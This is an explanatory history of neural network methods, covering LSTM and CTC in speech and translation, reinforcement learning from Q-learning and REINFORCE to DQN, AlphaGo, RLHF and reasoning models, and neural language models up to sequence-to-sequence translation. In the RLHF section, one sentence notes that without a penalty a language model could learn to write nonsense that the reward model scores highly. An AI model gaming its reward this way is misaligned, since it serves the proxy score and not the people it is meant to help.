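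Real speech has too many paths to list. A three-second recording with 200 steps a second and a transcript of 40 sounds has more than 10¹⁰⁰. Graves and colleagues avoided listing them by adding up their probabilities step by step. For each time step and each position in the transcript, the procedure stores the total probability of all the paths to that point, which it computes from at most three totals from the previous step. This takes about 49,000 entries for this recording. A similar pass backwards from the end provides the shares needed to compute the gradient.

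They tested the method on the TIMIT recordings with a bidirectional LSTM of 114,662 weights. The table gives the error rate in identifying speech sounds.

| System | Error, percent |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, each sound modelled separately | 38.9 |
| Hidden Markov model, with neighbouring sounds taken into account | 35.2 |
| Hybrid of LSTM and hidden Markov model | 33.8 |
| The same hybrid, with short and long sounds weighted equally | 31.6 |
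| Connectionist temporal classification, simple decoding | 31.5 |
| Connectionist temporal classification, better decoding | 30.5 |

The new objective beat the best hybrid by only about one percentage point, and the difference was not significant with simple decoding. Its main advantage was that it needed neither aligned training data nor a second model. The hidden Markov models in the comparison could also have been stronger, since they included no information about which sounds tend to follow each other.

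### From contests to products

In 2009 an LSTM system by Graves won three contests in reading connected handwriting, in French, Farsi and Arabic. Schmidhuber calls these the first international competitions won by a recurrent network. Graves's system misread about 7 percent of the words in the main test of the Arabic contest, against about 11 percent for the best rival. Graves and his co-authors reported the same year that their network correctly read 79.7 percent of the words in English text written on an electronic whiteboard, compared with 65.0 percent for a hidden Markov model. The networks were small, and Graves's software ran on ordinary processors.

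Speech took longer. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton reached an error rate of 17.7 percent on TIMIT with three stacked bidirectional layers. This isn't directly comparable with the 30.5 percent of 2006, because they followed the usual practice of merging similar sounds before counting errors. Their comparisons between networks of similar size are more informative. With about 3.8 million weights and the 2006 objective, one layer had an error rate of 23.0 percent, no better than the pre-trained feedforward network of 2009, and three layers had 18.6 percent. Reading in only one direction raised the error rate by about one point. With ordinary tanh neurons instead of memory cells, a three-layer network had an error rate of 37.6 percent.

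At Google, Haşim Sak, Andrew Senior and Françoise Beaufays used a large cluster of machines to train LSTMs on about 1,900 hours of transcribed voice searches. In 2014 they reported that a two-layer LSTM outperformed a feedforward network with ten times as many weights. Google announced in 2015 that an LSTM had cut errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49 percent, though the company had also collected voicemails that users donated to help improve the transcripts. The same year it moved voice search on Android phones to LSTMs trained with connectionist temporal classification.

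Google Translate followed in 2016 with two connected stacks of LSTMs, one to read the sentence and one to write the translation. On a set of simple isolated sentences, human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors than in the old phrase-by-phrase system. Training for one language pair took about six days on 96 of Nvidia's K80 graphics cards. Once trained, the model ran about 3.4 times faster on Google's own AI chip than on ordinary processors. According to Schmidhuber, by 2016 LSTMs accounted for more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centres used to run neural networks.

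### Which parts mattered

In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Klaus Greff and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested which refinements mattered by changing one component of the standard cell at a time. They ran the standard cell and eight variants on speech, handwriting and music tasks, with 200 random settings for each combination. The 5,400 runs took about 15 years of processor time. No variant was clearly better than the standard cell. Removing the forget gate or the output function *h* hurt performance most, while removing the "peepholes", extra connections that gave the gates access to the cell's state, made little difference. Graves's 2006 networks had included peepholes, so not every addition had been worthwhile.

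In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever searched more widely, generating more than ten thousand designs by altering existing ones. None consistently beat both the LSTM and a simpler gated cell from 2014. When they removed the LSTM's gates one at a time, the forget gate mattered most and the output gate hardly at all. Setting the forget gate's initial bias to 1 brought the LSTM level with the simpler cell.

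The 1997 design therefore lacked the most important gate. But Jozefowicz and his co-authors found an exception in language modelling, the task of predicting the next word, where the LSTM did well without a forget gate. Translation is closer to that task than to speech, and the ends of its sentences are marked, so the original cell might have been good enough for it. The gate was also introduced within three years of the original paper, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already described the problem it solves in that paper. Its initial absence can therefore explain only a small part of the 18-year lag.

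### Accounting for the 18 years

Connectionist temporal classification came nine years after LSTM, which makes it a better candidate for a missing idea, but it needed no new mathematics. Its summing procedure adapts one that speech researchers already used to train hidden Markov models, and by 1998 LeCun's group had used a related sum over possible ways of cutting up a line of characters. The TIMIT speech data had been available since about 1990. The field was short of people who knew both speech recognition and neural networks and thought recurrent networks worth the trouble. Schmidhuber recalls raising public money for the work when few were interested.

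Whether an earlier discovery would have helped depends on the task. Training the 2006 TIMIT network takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, assuming a typical 100 passes through the data. A 1997 machine doing 100 million operations a second would have taken about three weeks. A patient group could have managed that, and Graves's handwriting networks were of a similar size. If the forget gate and the new objective had both existed in 1997, LSTMs might have won handwriting contests several years before 2009. The lack of these refinements was therefore probably the main constraint on handwriting recognition.

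Computers in 1997 were too slow for speech recognition with these networks. Training the three-layer network of 2013 would have taken about a year on a 1997 machine, and a single pass through Google's 1,900 hours of speech with a network of 10 million weights would have taken 13 years. Nobody in 1997 had a stream of voice searches to transcribe either, since those came from smartphone users.

Existing speech systems caused a further delay. Engineers had spent decades on pronunciation dictionaries, models of word order and separate models for each sound in each context. A new method had to outperform the whole system or work within it. Feedforward networks could easily replace the part that scores sounds, and they reached Android phones by 2012. That raised the standard for LSTMs, which later took over the same role. Even in 2015, Sak and his colleagues wrote that LSTMs trained with the simpler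 new objective had only equalled their best conventional LSTM system, and needed further changes to surpass it. LSTMs reached Android three years after feedforward networks, which is a reasonable estimate of how long the established technology directly delayed them. The indirect effect was larger, because competing with a stronger system meant that LSTMs needed more data and computing power before switching made sense.

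Speech recognition was therefore held back until 2006 by a lack of both refinements and computing power, and after that mainly by a lack of compute and data. Translation depended on compute even more. Training Google's English-to-French system took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to the 2017 paper on the Transformer, about 300 times as much as AlexNet. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, would have needed four years at its full test speed. Schmidhuber says that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper after his group's early work on learning languages with LSTM, though he adds that the results also "took a while to sink in". Translation also needed better methods. Google's engineers found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, and they needed residual connections to train their eight-layer stacks. They also used attention. Both techniques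 came into use for such networks only in 2014 and 2015.

### LSTMs after the Transformer

LSTMs' success in translation was brief. The gates at each step of an LSTM depend on the outputs of the previous step, so a graphics card has to process a sentence one step at a time during training, while the Transformer processes all positions at once. In 2020 Google Translate replaced its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, with a Transformer. It kept a recurrent network to generate the translation, which has to be produced one word after another anyway. LSTMs also remained in use on devices with little memory and in game-playing programs. Google's 2019 on-device speech recognizer used them, as did the systems that beat professional players at *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*.

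Recent revivals of the LSTM remove the gates' dependence on earlier outputs, which made training slow. If the gates use only the current input, the state is a weighted running sum, and a graphics card can compute all of a sequence's running sums in parallel. In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Leo Feng and colleagues simplified the LSTM in this way and made a training step 235 times faster on sequences of 512 steps. The same year, Hochreiter's group in Linz presented xLSTM. One of its two cell types makes the same change and stores a grid of numbers instead of a single number. Both types use an exponential function in the gates, so that a new input can outweigh what the cell already holds.

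In 2025 the group trained a version of xLSTM with 7 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Its state stays the same size however long the text becomes, whereas a standard Transformer stores data for every earlier token. The group also used xLSTM in TiRex, a model with about 35 million weights that forecasts time series. Time series forecasting was the first application the 1997 paper listed for future work.

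## Reinforcement learning from Q-learning to game play and language models

The cheque reader, AlexNet and Google's speech recognizer all learned from examples labelled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and occasionally receives a reward, such as points in a game. It has to learn which of its actions earned the reward. Two of the main methods for this date from 1989 and 1992, and the largest successes of both came more than 20 years later.

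### Q-learning and REINFORCE

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses the best actions afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. After each action, the program observes the reward *r* and the new state *s′*, and corrects its estimate:

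new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions available in the new state, and α is the step size. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 more than the old estimate. The new estimate is therefore 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

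The rule corrects one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. It is also off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best actions from data the program collected while acting differently, for instance at random.

REINFORCE doesn't need to estimate values. It makes the program choose its actions at random with adjustable probabilities, and raises the probability of actions that turn out well. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule for a neuron that outputs 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, where *p* is the sigmoid of its weighted input:

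change in weight = α × (r − b) × (y − p) × x

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the neuron's randomly sampled output, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. With a weight of 0 and an input of 1, *p* is 0.5. If the baseline is 0.4, α is 0.5, and the neuron outputs 1 and receives a reward of 1, the weight rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15, and *p* rises to about 0.54.

Williams, who had also co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation, proved that, on average, these changes follow the gradient of the expected reward. A single change can be far from the average, so learning is noisy. He included a version that adds up the contributions of every step, for cases where the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. Methods of this kind are called policy gradient methods.

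### Backgammon

Reinforcement learning had an early success with TD-Gammon, a small network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained to estimate the outcome of a backgammon game from the position on the board. It learned by playing against itself, using a relative of Q-learning called temporal difference learning, which moves the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. A parameter λ sets how much of each correction also goes to earlier positions. At λ = 0.7, a position three moves earlier receives 0.7³, or 34 percent, of the correction.

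*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network with 40 hidden neurons that reached a strong intermediate level after playing 200,000 games against itself. Its only input was the number of pieces at each point, yet it played as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. He then added hand-designed inputs to make version 1.0, which lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.1, which had more training and also looked ahead at the opponent's replies, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. That is a small sample for a game with dice, but experts also began to copy some of the program's opening moves.

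The computation was modest. According to slides from TU Chemnitz, the network had 198 inputs, which gave it about 8,000 weights. A game lasts about 55 moves, with about 20 legal moves to score each time, so choosing the moves for 200,000 games takes roughly 3.5 × 10¹² operations. That would take about ten hours at 100 million operations a second. Tech Monitor reported that Tesauro used an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and even a much slower machine would have finished in weeks.

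Early attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalled a widespread belief that the approach was a special case that worked only in backgammon. Tesauro had pointed out why backgammon suited the approach. Dice make a program explore positions it would otherwise never reach. They also bring games to an end even when the moves are random, so there is always a result to learn from. A small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which makes the function easier to learn. Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are enough to beat a human beginner, whereas the value of a chess piece depends much more on where the others stand.

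In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) replaced TD-Gammon's learning method with a far cruder one to test how much the original had contributed. They started with all weights at zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and moved the weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's whenever the challenger won. After 100,000 rounds, their network won 40 percent of its games against a moderately good public program. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and to the nature of backgammon, in which a lucky roll can reverse the game even at a late stage. But winning 40 percent of games against that program is far short of TD-Gammon's near-parity with a world champion, so temporal difference learning must have added a good deal.

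### Runaway values

Researchers had another reason to avoid neural networks. Value estimates can grow without limit when a program combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and a learned function that shares weights across many states. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

Two states and one weight *w* are enough to show it. The program estimates the value of state A as *w* and that of state B as 2*w*. A always leads to B, B always ends the game, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of *w* is zero. If the data contains only the step from A to B, the target for A is γ × 2*w*, and each update gives

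new w = w + α × (2γw − w)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, *w* grows by 9.8 percent per update and reaches about 11,000 times its starting value after 100 updates. Each update raises the estimate for A towards the estimate for B, but it also raises B's estimate because the two share a weight.

Removing any part of the triad solves the problem in this example. If A and B have separate entries in a table, raising A doesn't change B. If the target is the actual result of the game, *w* shrinks towards zero. And if the program learns equally often from both steps, as it would by playing normally, the second step multiplies *w* by 0.6 and outweighs the first.

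John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an influential analysis of such divergence in 1997. Mnih and colleagues note that most researchers then concentrated on linear functions of hand-designed features, which had better convergence guarantees. The theory showed only that divergence was possible, and later experiments with deep networks found that estimates rarely grew without limit. More often they grew very large early in training and then recovered. The field may therefore have been more cautious than it needed to be, although this was hard to test without fast hardware.

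### The Deep Q-Network

In 2013 DeepMind, a London company, combined Q-learning with a convolutional network to play Atari 2600 video games. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) received the screen image and the score, and output one value for each joystick action. It beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, that a larger version beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29.

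Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had proposed in 1992, was one of two techniques that made training stable. The program stores past steps and trains on a random sample of them. Learning only from the latest steps is erratic because successive screens are nearly identical and a change in strategy can suddenly change what the program sees. Random samples include steps from many situations and older strategies, and the program can use each step more than once.

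The second technique computes the targets with a separate copy of the network, called the target network, which stays fixed for thousands of updates before the current version replaces it. An update that raises the estimate for one screen therefore doesn't immediately raise the target. In the two-state example, if the data still lacked the step from B, a target network would delay the divergence but not prevent it, because *w* would nearly double with every new copy. If replay supplied both steps equally often, each copy would shrink *w* to about 40 percent of its previous value. Neither technique removes the deadly triad, so DQN's stability was mostly an experimental finding.

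The 2015 paper includes an ablation on five games. Mnih and colleagues trained every combination of the two techniques for 10 million frames at three learning rates and kept the best average score. They also tested a single linear layer in place of the deep network, with both techniques kept. The table gives the results for three of the games, and its first four columns also appear in lecture slides from Duke University (2025).

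| Game | Neither technique | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Both, with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 2,347 |

Replay improved scores more than the target network did in these games. On Breakout, the deep network without replay scored about as badly as the linear layer with replay, so the deep network and replay would each have been of little use without the other.

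Experience replay was 21 years old in 2013, so the field had mainly lacked a way to train a deep network on images. The 2013 program cropped the screen to a square because it used AlexNet's code for graphics cards, which needed square images. In his count on Edge, Wissner-Gross instead credits the release of the Atari test set two years before the *Nature* paper.

Hardware explains most of that delay. The 2013 version needed about 50 hours of training per game, judging by the training curves reprinted in Chandrasekaran's lecture slides, which share the paper's title, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2015 version trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Its network does about 9 million multiplications per screen. Assuming it updates its weights on 32 stored steps after every fourth action, training on one game takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is a sixteenth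 of the computation used to train AlexNet, but a machine doing 100 million operations a second would have needed over nine years. The replay memory held a million screens, or about 7 gigabytes, while a workstation in Lin's time had tens of megabytes. Lin could test replay only on small problems, where its benefits were also smaller.

### Policy gradients for Go and language

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57 percent of them correctly. DeepMind then improved the network with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. REINFORCE was only part of AlphaGo's success, because the program also relied on a search through possible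 moves.

A language model can use the same two steps. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, a step called pre-training. Policy gradients then treat each word as an action and the finished text as an episode with one reward at the end, the case Williams had covered in 1992. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied REINFORCE to translation and summarization. The network had to learn next-word prediction first, because one that chose at random among thousands of words would almost never produce a usable sentence. A similar step in Google's 2016 translation system raised an automatic quality score for English to French, but human raters saw no improvement.

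The automatic score was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces it with a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score such that

probability that people prefer A to B = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, it could learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

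*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's version, InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Later that year, 30 years after Williams's paper, OpenAI used the same approach in a mass-market product, ChatGPT.

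### REINFORCE again

OpenAI had used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method from 2017 that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. PPO also trains another network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. These measures help when training starts from a random network, which an unlucky update can ruin. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that a pre-trained model doesn't need this protection. In their experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO, and a variant with a better baseline did better still.

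The variant has the model write several answers to the same question, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. Suppose one answer out of four is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The correct answer's baseline is 0, so the update makes its words more likely, with a weight of 1. Each wrong answer's baseline is ⅓, so the update makes its words less likely, with a weight of ⅓. The same year, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method called group relative policy optimization. It subtracts the average reward of all the answers, including the one being scored, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It also keeps PPO's limit on large updates. With four answers, including an answer's own reward in the average only multiplies every weight by ¾.

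Training on questions with checkable answers doesn't require a reward model, since a short program can compare the final number with the known solution. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero from a pre-trained model with this kind of reward and no worked examples. During training, its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own steps. DeepSeek later said the training took about 101,000 hours on graphics cards, compared with 2.8 million for the model it started from. Other companies trained their reasoning models in similar ways in 2025 and 2026, and extended the approach to programming, where software can test the answers.

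### A missing complement

One interpretation is that REINFORCE needed a complementary method to supply it with a few good answers to reinforce, rather than more compute of its own or a refinement. If all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the baseline and the model's weights don't change. A model that is right 1 percent of the time has about a 47 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. But a random network that has to produce a particular sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a chance of about one in 10⁴⁷, which is too small for any plausible increase in computing speed to overcome.

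Results with weaker models fit this interpretation. In 2022 *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues) repeatedly trained a model with 6 billion weights on its own successful solutions to school maths problems, a method close to a policy gradient. The trained model solved only about 11 percent of new problems. In 2025 Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on a number puzzle. The one with 0.5 billion weights learned only to guess, while those with 1.5 billion or more learned to search for the solution. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives less direct evidence. It found that random rewards raised one model's maths score by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other families of models, so much of the 21-point gain came from habits the model had already acquired in pre-training.

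Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a pre-trained model. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that pre-trained models solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when allowed hundreds of attempts at each. The training had mainly made good answers more frequent. A group at Nvidia replied that, after longer training, a model could solve some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Both results are compatible with reinforcement learning needing a good starting model.

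Reinforcement learning can succeed without a pre-trained model, as it did in Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started from random play, without any human games, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. When a program plays itself at Go, one side always wins, so it can learn from every game. A pre-trained model is needed where success is rare at first, as it is in writing and mathematics.

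### Whether the complement reduces to compute

The model with 1.5 billion weights that solved the number puzzle belonged to a series trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 340,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet. ASCI Red would have needed nearly 5,000 years to do this. In this sense, what reinforcement learning had lacked was mostly the compute used in pre-training. But pre-training also required text from the web and a network design that made good use of it, so a fast enough computer in 1992 would not have been sufficient.

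If Williams had been given the finished model in 1992, he would have lacked the compute to train it with reinforcement learning. Producing one word takes about 3 billion operations, or 30 seconds at 100 million operations a second. A 500-word answer would have taken four hours, and generating 100,000 answers to learn from would have taken 48 years. The small share of compute that reinforcement learning used at OpenAI and DeepSeek is therefore misleading for the early part of the lag, because 2 percent of GPT-3's training compute is still 11,000 times as much as AlexNet's. In 1992, researchers would have needed both the pre-trained model and the compute to run it.

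By 2020 this had changed. OpenAI had GPT-3 and could easily afford the extra training, so the delay of about two years for human feedback was mostly spent collecting comparisons and getting the method to work. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took until 2024 or 2025. GPT-3's weakness at mathematics explains some of that delay, but the models of 2022 and 2023 could already solve many school problems. A laboratory that had persisted in training those models with plain REINFORCE might have had a reasoning model a year or two earlier.

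## Neural language models from 2003 to 2018

The pre-trained models that made REINFORCE useful go back to *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), which trained a network to predict the next word. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had described a first version of the network in 2000, and GPT-3 still shared its basic parts in 2020. Neural language models reached a mass product only in 2016, when Google Translate switched to them, 13 years after the 2003 paper.

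### Word vectors and a fixed window

The standard language models of the time were n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. To estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "the red", such a model divides the number of times "the red wheelbarrow" occurs in the training text by the number of times "the red" occurs. If the full sequence never occurs, the model falls back on a shorter one, such as "red wheelbarrow".

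A standard n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols. Bengio and colleagues gave the example that seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in training should make a model consider "A dog was running in a room" more likely. Counting word sequences can't do this, because the two sentences share almost no words.

Their network stores a word vector, a list of 30 to 100 adjustable numbers, for each word. Backpropagation adjusts the vectors together with the other weights, so words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. In the largest version, the network looked up the vectors of the previous five words and joined them into one list of 500 numbers. A hidden layer of 60 tanh neurons processed this list, and an output layer computed a score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax then turned the scores into probabilities:

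probability of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all words

With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Small changes in a vector change the probabilities only slightly, so the network also learns something about dogs from a sentence about a cat if the two words have similar vectors.

### The cost of the output layer

The softmax sums over the whole vocabulary, so the network has to score every word to find the probability of one, whereas an n-gram model only has to look up a few stored numbers. The vocabulary had 17,964 words, and each score used 561 weights: 500 from the word vectors, 60 from the hidden neurons and one bias. The output layer therefore had 10.1 million weights, compared with about 30,000 in the hidden layer, and accounted for 99.7 percent of the computation. With a vocabulary of a million words, which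 Google later used for voice search, it would have needed 561 million weights to predict each word.

The training text was 14 million words of Associated Press news. Five passes through it took about three weeks on 40 processors. At six operations per weight for each word, the total was roughly

6 × 10.1 × 10⁶ × 14 × 10⁶ × 5 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

This is about a hundredth of the computation AlexNet needed, so AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done it in a little over an hour if the program had used them as efficiently as AlexNet did.

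The table gives perplexity on new text. Perplexity expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words, so lower is better. The Brown corpus is a small collection of varied English texts.

| | Brown corpus | Associated Press news |
|---|---|---|
| Words of training text | 800,000 | 14 million |
| Best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Neural network alone | 276 | not given |
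| Neural network averaged with a trigram model | 252 | 109 |

The combined model reduced perplexity by 19 percent on the small corpus but only 7 percent on the large one. More training might have improved the result on the large corpus, since the network showed no sign of overfitting after five passes. On the Brown corpus, giving the network four previous words instead of two lowered its perplexity from 293 to 279, while a longer context barely helped the n-gram models.

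These gains were real, but engineers had ways to improve their models that took less computation. In 2001 Goodman, in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, combined several n-gram refinements and cut perplexity by 38 to 50 percent compared with a plain trigram model. His result isn't directly comparable with Bengio's, because Bengio's n-gram models already included some of those refinements. Still, it wasn't obvious that another 7 percent was worth three weeks on a cluster.

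### A trillion words of counts

Counting needs only one pass through the text, and many machines can share the work. Google used this to count text on a scale that no neural network could match. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google. Och showed a chart in which translation quality rose with every doubling of the training text, up to more than a trillion words. Academics in the audience feared that years of their research had become irrelevant.

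Franz and Brants (2006) announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that Google would publish counts of word sequences from 1.02 trillion words of web pages. The release included 1.18 billion five-word sequences that each occurred at least 40 times. The source text was 73,000 times as long as the one Bengio's group had used.

Google also simplified the method to handle more data. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens with a technique they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing from the training text, the technique multiplies the score of the sequence without its first word by 0.4. For example, if "the red wheelbarrow" never occurs, "red" occurs 10,000 times and "red wheelbarrow" occurs 50 times, the score is 0.4 × 50/10,000 = 0.002. The scores don't add up to one, as probabilities should,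 but translation only needs to rank candidate sentences. With enough text, the results came close to those of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues noted in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013) that Kneser-Ney smoothing had taken 400 machines two days for 31 billion words.

At the speed of the 2003 experiment, training the neural network on a trillion words for one pass would have taken about 840 years on 40 processors, or 84 years on 400. Bengio and colleagues mentioned a sampling technique that made training a variant of their network 100 times faster. If it had worked equally well here, 400 processors would have needed ten months. Google had the computing resources to do that by 2007, but a network with 60 hidden neurons couldn't have learned much of what a trillion words contain, and a larger one would have needed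 even more computation.

The problem persisted after neural networks had become much better. In the talk *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, Google researcher Chelba (2017) compared the perplexity of Kneser-Ney models and recurrent networks on different amounts of text.

| Training text | Kneser-Ney n-gram model | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion words, standard benchmark | 67.6 | 51.3 |
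| 10 billion words of search queries | 114.5 | 111.1 |
| 100 billion words of search queries | 87.9 | 101.0 |

The network easily beat the n-gram model on the benchmark but did worse on the largest set of queries. It had 4.1 billion weights in both query tests, while the n-gram model grew from 4.1 billion to 24.5 billion stored values. An n-gram model grows automatically as it counts more text, whereas enlarging a neural network requires paying for more training. Search queries are also short, so a network benefits less from its longer memory. The result reflects a limited budget at least as much as a weakness of neural networks.

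### Cheaper output layers and longer memory

The output layer was the obvious place to save computation. One solution arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so the network makes a series of yes-or-no choices instead of scoring every word. *Word and Phrase Translation with word2vec* (2017) gives the computation as proportional to log₂ of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 17,964 words needs at most 15 choices. At 561 weights per choice, Bengio's whole network would have used about 39,000 weights per word instead of 10.1 million, a 260-fold reduction.

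Bengio's group had suggested such a tree in 2003, and Frédéric Morin and Bengio built one in 2005. It was far faster than the full output layer but somewhat less accurate. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) describes an alternative, which trains the network to distinguish the real next word from a few random ones. Both techniques made better use of existing chips. Neither displaced n-gram models, even though the tree was available more than ten years before Google Translate switched to neural networks. The 2012 experiments still used only 47 million words of text.

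In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues replaced the fixed window with a recurrent network, which could in principle use all the preceding text. In a speech recognition test on the *Wall Street Journal*, the recurrent network made 18 percent fewer errors than an n-gram model trained on the same text. On a harder test, it made about 5 percent fewer, even though the n-gram model was trained on much more text. Mikolov mainly added compute to an old design and showed that it worked. Jeffrey Elman had described this kind of network in 1990, and Bengio's group had listed recurrence as future work.

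### Keeping only the word vectors

In 2013 Mikolov, by then at Google, went in the opposite direction and removed most of the network. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced the method known as word2vec. The paper gives the training cost as

cost = passes through the text × words in the text × cost per word

Since the total amount of computation is fixed, using less per word allows training on more text. In one version of word2vec, the network averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word from the average, without a hidden layer. The table shows the computation per word for a context of ten words, vectors of 100 numbers, 500 hidden neurons and a vocabulary of a million words.

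| Design | Weights used per predicted word |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer and full output layer | 500.5 million |
| Hidden layer and tree | 511,000 |
| Tree without a hidden layer, as in word2vec | 3,000 |

Word2vec is a poor language model because averaging discards word order. Users threw away the prediction part and kept the vectors as inputs for other networks, such as those that find names in a text. Word2vec made compute much more usable, and it changed the purpose of training from predicting words to producing vectors.

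Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston had already done something similar in 2008. In a larger study published in 2011, their group trained word vectors for several weeks on about 850 million words of unlabelled text and reused them for four standard language tasks. The score for finding names rose from 81.5 to 88.7, close to that of the best hand-designed system. Researchers therefore knew by 2011 that training on unlabelled text could help with other tasks, although the group had reused only the first layer of the network.

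### From translation to the Transformer

In older translation systems, a language model only helped rank candidate sentences that other software had assembled. In sequence-to-sequence learning, the language model produces the translation. This method uses two connected networks, an encoder and a decoder, as Google's 2016 system did. In its basic form, the encoder's final state becomes the decoder's starting state. Saphra and colleagues trace this arrangement to 1997 and attribute its revival in 2013 to the growing power of GPUs.

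In 2014, Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used the added compute to train a four-layer LSTM for translation, which took about ten days on eight graphics cards. Four cards ran the layers, and the other four computed the output layer for a vocabulary of 80,000 words. The output layer was also the step that took the most computation in 2003, but by 2014 a laboratory could buy enough hardware for it. Averaging the predictions of five such networks gave a score of 34.8 on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system.

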